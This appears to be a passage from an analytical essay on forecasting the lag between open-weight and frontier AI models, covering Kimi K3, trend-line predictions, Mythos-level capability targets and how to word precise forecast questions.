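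Two days after Kimi K3 launched, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had been six to eight months by conventional wisdom and was now approaching "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. Both were less than six weeks old, but Kimi K3 had not matched either of them, so their age does not measure the lag. By the time Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index and almost five months behind on the ECI.

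thezvi was more cautious in *On Kimi K3*, and thought the model was fewer months behind than its predecessors but that "the months are denser now". The ECI supports this. At its recent speed, the frontier gains 3.5 points in three months, which would have taken seven months at the speed of the older models. thezvi also noted that all Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, typically with far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol used. A forecast based on those scores would be too optimistic for anyone with a smaller budget.

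In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expected open-weight developers to keep following the frontier closely until money ran short. He thought Chinese laboratories would be the first to have trouble raising funds, perhaps in late 2026, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits his prediction that open-weight developers would stay close. If funding problems began in December 2026, his forecast would put the effects between March and September 2027.

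### A trend line that ended on 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) gave the most exact forecast. It plotted how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap that had been shrinking since summer 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December, about six months away at the time. Dborin attached a joking warning to the forecast, then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks.

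The average lag across those benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the others it had grown moderately. The downward trend on the headline index therefore reflected rapid progress in coding, and it could continue to zero only if the lag also fell rapidly on the other benchmarks or if coding came to dominate the index.

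On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. He used the Progress Index, so his figure alone does not settle a forecast about the Intelligence Index. But K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index in October, so it had not caught up there either. The flat average was off by less than two months, compared with three for the trend line.

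The lags that yaroslavvb calculated on the Intelligence Index show how sensitive such a line is to the choice of releases. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 that June. A line from V3 to V4 Pro reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches zero in late March 2027. Ending the line at a release less than two months later therefore moves the date by half a year. Both lines also start at the widest gap on record, which makes the decline look steeper, and if extended past zero, both imply an ever-growing lead for open-weight models.

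### When open-weight models will match Claude Mythos

Forecasts became useful to software companies when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the companies wanted to know how long they had to fix flaws in their software. Citizen Hacker, a website that tracks this question, based three targets on Mythos Preview's scores. The last column shows the best open-weight scores at the time, except for SWE-bench Pro, where it shows the best score from any model available without restrictions.

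| Ability | Test | Target | Best at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 59.1% |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym (1,507 real software flaws) | 83.1% | 68.7% |

Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% chance that downloadable models would reach all three before the end of 2026. Its main reason was that the time needed to match a closed model had fallen from 440 days to 106. The site fitted curves to past scores and resampled the data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. This method accounts for noise in the past trend but not for the chance that the trend will change.

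The site's own figures suggest that 85% was too high. It judged that reasoning would not delay the result, yet open-weight models were 6.1 points short of the target on GPQA Diamond and gaining about 2 points a quarter. At that rate they would reach it in January 2027, after the deadline. If the three targets are independent, an 85% chance of reaching all of them also requires about a 95% chance of reaching each. The site also alternated between "unrestricted" and "open-weight" models, although a closed model on general sale, such as Claude Fable 5, could count as unrestricted but not as open-weight.

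A more cautious forecast, from June 2026, was that open-weight models would match Claude Mythos in eight to twelve months, between February and June 2027. On one kind of test, AISI's new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Mythos 5 sooner than that. It came out about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

This is not a full match, because neither model completed AISI's hardest network and a harder test might still separate them. Barry's wider set of cyber tests also gave a longer lag for GLM-5.3. The AISI results do not settle Citizen Hacker's forecast, which depends on three different benchmarks and runs until 31 December.

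### What a good forecast has to fix

New closed models keep changing what "the frontier" refers to. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and the longest lead since then was o1's, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A six-month forecast about the frontier therefore has to allow for three or four new leaders that nobody has tested yet. A forecast about a named model avoids this problem, but it must also name the version, because the o3 that OpenAI released was different from the one it had announced.

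A forecast also needs to specify the score and the edition of the test. When Epoch AI calculated the ECI in May 2026, GLM-5.1 was 0.06 points short of GPT-5, which made Kimi K2.6 the first open-weight model to match it. In the September edition, GLM-5.1 is 0.85 points ahead of GPT-5 and is therefore the first. The date of the first match differs by only 13 days between the editions, but a forecast with a deadline in that gap would have resolved No under the May edition and Yes under the September one.

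Forecasts omit the inference budget more often than any other detail. None of the predictions about o1, o3 or Kimi K3 described here set a limit on tokens or cost per task, even though o3's best scores required spending thousands of dollars per puzzle and a weaker model can sometimes reach a target with more samples.

Forecasters could test whether open-weight models catch up by asking, "Will anyone other than OpenAI publish, by 17 August 2027, the weights of a model that scores at least 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own test, for no more than $2 per puzzle?" The target is GPT-6.2 Astra's score, and the deadline is nine months after its release. The wording rules out OpenAI's own models, scores just below the target and unlimited budgets, and the answer doesn't depend on which closed model leads at the deadline. But the question covers only one kind of puzzle, and a developer could reach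 the target by training specifically for ARC. A forecast about general ability would need several such questions on different tasks, including private tests that developers cannot prepare for.
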